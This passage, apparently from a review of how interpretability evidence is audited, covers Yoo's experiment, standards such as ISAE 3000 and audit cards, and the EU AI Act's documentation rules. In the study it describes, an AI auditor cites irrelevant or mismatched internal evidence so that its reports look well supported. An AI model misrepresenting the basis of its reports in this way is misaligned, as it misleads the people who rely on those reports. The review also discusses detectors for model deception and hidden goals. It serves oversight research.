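| Evidence package | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Surface and internal | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
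| Internal, from the wrong passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

Internal evidence alone did not make the reports more correct, and it weakened their grounding in 53 of the 60 cases. However, it made them look better supported. Reports cited about ten entries each with internal evidence and about four with surface evidence. They still cited nearly ten when the evidence came from the wrong passage. An automatic check that every cited entry exists would not have caught the problem, because all the entries were in the package.

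Reviewers gave 39 of the 60 mismatched reports 4 out of 5 for correctness and the worst possible score for misuse. One of the 39 covered two Chinese provisions on recommendation algorithms, the first of which requires inspectors to keep what they learn confidential, while the second lets people file complaints. The auditor correctly reported the duty of confidentiality but supported it with evidence about transparency from another passage. Someone who checked only whether the conclusion sounded right could easily have accepted the report. Only three of the 39 included a warning that their evidence was weak.

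The combined package scored highest on usefulness, but it also averaged about 23 entries, compared with about three in the surface package. The gain might come from having both kinds of evidence or just from having more evidence.

Yoo also ran a separate patching experiment on Gemma to test how much of the internal evidence had causal support. One of the two tasks tested whether the model could tell what a rule obliges people to do. In that task, patching the last token at layers 7 and 8 partly restored the right answer. The effect disappeared when Yoo changed the wording around the question, and the main result is based on six pairs of prompts. The auditor cited nearly every SAE label it received, but a label such as "accountability" is easy to fit into a report whether or not the feature affects the model's answer.

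The misuse scores partly follow from the study's design. Reports based on surface evidence had no internal evidence to misuse, and all 60 scored 1. In the mismatched reports, any internal evidence the auditor cited was irrelevant, and all 60 scored 5. The correctness scores, on which the count of 39 depends, are less certain because two reviewers agreed only weakly about correctness in a check on 20 of the passages (weighted kappa of 0.25).

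The study also used one small auditor and one small target model, and it did not test whether human auditors would make the same mistake. The auditor could reach the right answer by reading the policy passage and ignoring the package. An assessor judging whether a model was deceptive often has no text that settles the question, so irrelevant evidence could lead to a wrong conclusion as well as a wrong citation.

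Yoo considers a mismatched control essential for this kind of work. An assessment team could test its own analysts this way by occasionally giving them feature readings from another transcript. If their conclusions and confidence stay the same, the readings probably did not influence their judgement, even if the report cites them.

### Guidelines that reviewers keep revising

Reviewers need a way to learn from the faults that others find, such as a mismatched package. A journal usually reviews a paper once, before publication. Lan and colleagues propose continuous reviewing, in which researchers keep adding corrections and small results to the shared re-run platform mentioned earlier. A useful lesson could then become a guideline. For example, someone who had read the hospital case might propose that patching studies report the gap between two raw scores as well as a probability. Others would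 argue for or against the proposal on the guideline's own page, linking to experiments, and professional auditors could consult the page and follow its changes.

They cite three precedents. In biology, MIAME sets out the minimum information researchers must report about a microarray experiment, which measures the activity of many genes at once. In medicine, GRADE is a system for rating how certain the evidence is. In software engineering, High Integrity C++ sets rules for programming the software in cars, aircraft and other embedded systems.

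Interpretability needs counterparts to both MIAME and GRADE. A standard like MIAME would require a developer to disclose the layer, threshold and prompts behind a finding. But a fully documented analysis can still be a poor one, so an assessor would also need something like GRADE to judge how much confidence the finding deserves. Most of Lan and colleagues' sample guidelines cover how to do or report an experiment, with less on how to combine several imperfect results into one rating.

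Their third proposal comes closest to a rating. Software would link each claim to the experiments and assumptions it depends on. Suppose a developer says its model did not deceive users in a set of transcripts. That claim might depend on four assumptions: the "deception" feature is correctly labelled, it catches most known cases, the SAE still fits the current model, and the transcripts are the right ones. If each is 90% likely to be true and they are independent, the probability that all four hold is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If a later test lowers the third assumption's probability to 50%, the total falls to about 36%, and the system would alert everyone who follows the claim.

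The arithmetic is easy, but people or AI models would have to supply the percentages, and the four conditions are unlikely to be independent. Lan and colleagues therefore treat such scores as suggestions for people to check. The links may be more useful than the numbers because they show which claims to re-examine when an experiment fails.

A common objection to guidelines is that passing a checklist can make a study look sounder than it is. Lan and colleagues reply that guidelines should cover only the minimum and be one consideration among many. They add that passing an audit justifies more confidence in a finding but does not prove it, since the audit may have left something out.

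Their own hospital example shows why the objection matters, since the study would have passed a checklist that omitted the change of measure. The reply works well for researchers, who can keep arguing about a result, but less well for a regulator who must approve or reject a system by a deadline and may treat the minimum as enough.

Others object that the methods are changing too fast to standardise. Lan and colleagues expect broad techniques such as patching and steering to last, even if particular tools do not. Anthropic's shift from SAE features to written descriptions of activations partly supports both views. Detailed rules for SAEs would not have covered much of the later evidence, but a rule requiring a detection rate would have applied to both methods.

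### Audit cards

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard summary to record details that technical guidelines do not cover, such as who carried out an assessment, who paid for it and how long it took. The summary could be a separate document or part of a system card. It would give the reasons for the assessor's choices, list the assumptions and limitations, and cover six topics: who the assessors are, what they tested, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work.

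They scored 20 reports on advanced AI systems, published between 2023 and early 2025, to see how much of this information assessors already disclose. Each topic received 0 for no information, 1 for a minimal account and 2 for a comprehensive one. The average scores were 1.30 for limitations, 1.15 for methods, 0.56 for assumptions, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for the integrity of the process, which includes selection and payment. Seven reports gave some information about access or resources, but none gave a comprehensive account.

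None of the 20 stated when its results would expire, although Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to do so. A card for a lie-detecting probe could require remeasuring the detection rate whenever the developer changes the weights or the chat template.

Staufer and colleagues scored only disclosure. A report would receive full marks for review even if nobody had reviewed it, as long as its writers disclosed this and explained why. They also acknowledge that the cards would add work for small organisations with little time, and that readers would still have trouble verifying a card's claims. For the details of a method, they refer assessors to specialist guidance, which is still at an early stage for interpretability. An audit card could therefore record that an assessor had three weeks and no access to activations, but another document would have to explain whether the circuit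 finding still holds under a different measure.

### How auditors decide that evidence is enough

In auditing, assurance means an independent check that gives readers more confidence in someone else's claim. The main general standard for assurance outside financial statements is *International Standard on Assurance Engagements (ISAE) 3000 Revised*, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes standards for auditors. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), the edition adopted in Malaysia, contains the full text.

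An auditor who follows the standard must base a conclusion on "sufficient appropriate evidence", which means enough evidence that is also relevant and reliable. According to the standard, more evidence may not make up for poor quality. For example, adding role-played cases for the earlier deception detector may not make up for the poor quality of that kind of evidence.

Several other requirements bear directly on interpretability findings:

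- The auditor must consider evidence that contradicts a claim as well as evidence that supports it. When two sources disagree, the auditor has to decide what further work would resolve the conflict. In Anthropic's case of the calculator that returned 492, an auditor could not cite the attribution graph and leave out the active deception features.
- A company's written assurances cannot replace other evidence that the auditor could reasonably expect to obtain. METR's reviews of Anthropic relied partly on written answers. Under ISAE 3000 such answers would count as evidence, but they would not be enough by themselves.
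- If a company's claim relies on an expert's work, the auditor must consider that expert's competence and objectivity and understand the work as far as its importance requires. An auditor can bring in an outside interpretability expert but remains responsible for the conclusion.
- An auditor who cannot get enough evidence must qualify the conclusion, decline to give one, or withdraw. If the company's restrictions would clearly make a conclusion impossible, the auditor should normally refuse the job as an assurance engagement.

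The standard allows two levels of assurance. With reasonable assurance, the auditor states a positive opinion, for example that a claim is correct in all important respects. With limited assurance, the auditor does less work and reports whether they found anything suggesting the claim is wrong. A report that nothing was found has the same weakness as a negative finding about a model's internals. The auditor must therefore summarise the work done and warn readers that limited assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance.

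A harder problem for AI assessors is finding the suitable criteria an auditor needs to judge a claim. The criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and the report's readers must have access to them. Nobody has agreed such criteria for the claim "the model has no hidden goals". An auditor could more easily check that a named probe, at a fixed threshold, flagged none of 3,000 listed transcripts. But readers might take a favourable opinion on that narrow claim as approval of the broad one.

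ISAE 3000 does not require reproducibility either. The auditor's records must allow an experienced auditor with no connection to the job to understand what the team did, what it found and which judgements it made. Records could meet that test without including the random seeds or the SAE needed to repeat the analysis. Readers of the report also do not normally see these records, which belong to the auditor's working file.

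The standard has applied to assurance reports dated on or after 15 December 2015. It is not a law, and it binds only auditors who claim to follow it or who must do so under a contract or local rules. It contains nothing specific to AI models or their internals, but its requirements on missing evidence are still useful. An assessor who is refused access to a model's activations would have to say how the refusal affects the conclusion.

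### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires documentation for high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. As Mahale quotes it, Annex IV requires providers to describe "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and to assess the technical measures that help people interpret the system's outputs. Mahale regards interpretability as the obvious source for this material, but neither passage mentions activations, features or circuits. Because Annex IV lists the "general logic" among the design specifications, a provider could argue that a plain account of how it designed the system is enough.

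Neither passage requires checking whether a second analyst would give the same account. Mahale proposes filling that gap with a filability rule, which would require most defensible analyses to agree.

Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions based on high-risk systems a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Someone refused a loan would probably want to know that missed payments counted against them, and would learn little from being told that the decision formed in the model's early layers. Internal evidence could still help the lender check that the stated reason was the real one, though the article does not require this. Article 13 requires systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output. According to Lan and colleagues, the Act doesn't make clear how much transparency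 this means, a gap acknowledged in accompanying guidance.

The Act is law, but its main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, 2 August 2028.

Most findings that developers now publish concern general-purpose models, which have separate rules. Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 of the Act has required providers of the most powerful of these models to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods and to document their attempts to make the models misbehave. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, completed in July 2025, offers a way to show compliance.

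The code's safety chapter commits signatories to evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. They must also use qualified independent evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to one already shown to be safe and for companies that have searched and found nobody suitable. The reproducibility commitment is more specific than anything in ISAE 3000 or the quoted parts of Annex IV, but it requires only consistent results from the same data, methods, code and conditions, not robustness. An analysis using any one of Mahale's settings could meet it by producing the same circuit each time. The code does not generally require internal evidence for compliance, so a company can rely mainly on behavioural tests.

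Staufer and colleagues compared 21 laws, voluntary standards and company policies in early 2025. Only two called for reports to disclose the assessor's access and resources, and eight covered the integrity of the process. Of the six jurisdictions compared, only the EU covered every topic on the audit card, based on the Act and the third draft of the code together.

Some US sector rules and guidance call for explanations without specifying how to produce them. Lan and colleagues describe a 2023 circular in which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rejected generic reasons for refusing credit. A lender that relied on spending data had to identify the behaviour that led to the refusal. In non-binding draft guidance from 2025 on AI in medical devices, the Food and Drug Administration emphasises clear interpretation but acknowledges that authorised devices often offer limited explanations.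 A company could try to satisfy either agency by changing a system's inputs and recording how the outputs change, without examining the model's internals.

An assessor can ask for more than these rules require. ISAE 3000 requires auditors to agree on detailed written terms before they start, and an assessor could use such terms to obtain the items that are still only proposals. In the table, the entries for ISAE 3000 apply only to auditors who work under it, and the entries for the code apply only to companies that have signed it.

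| Link | What the report would need to state | What an existing rule requires | What is only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Which snapshot the analyst used, and whether it matches the released model | ISAE 3000: identify what the auditor assessed | A published hash of the weights, and conditions under which the finding expires |
| Tool | Detection and false-alarm rates, and whether a retrained tool gives the same answer | ISAE 3000: consider how reliable the evidence is | Tests on known cases and across random seeds |
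| Analytic choices | The method, measure, threshold and prompts, and which alternatives the analyst tried | Code of Practice: evaluations that others can reproduce | The share of defensible settings that support the claim, as Mahale suggests |
| Result | All relevant results, including failed and conflicting ones, with the variation between runs | ISAE 3000: consider contradictory evidence. Code of Practice: consistent results under the same conditions | A public record of re-runs, as Lan and colleagues suggest |
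| Claim | Whether the finding is a correlation or a cause, what it assumes, and how much a search could have missed | ISAE 3000: describe significant limitations where appropriate. AI Act, once the high-risk duties apply: describe the system's general logic | Stated causal assumptions, random-model controls, and the mismatched-evidence control that Yoo used |
| Report | Who did the work, with what access, time and funding, and what the developer withheld | ISAE 3000: summarise the work, state which independence rules apply, and qualify the conclusion if important evidence is missing | A full audit card, as Staufer and colleagues suggest |
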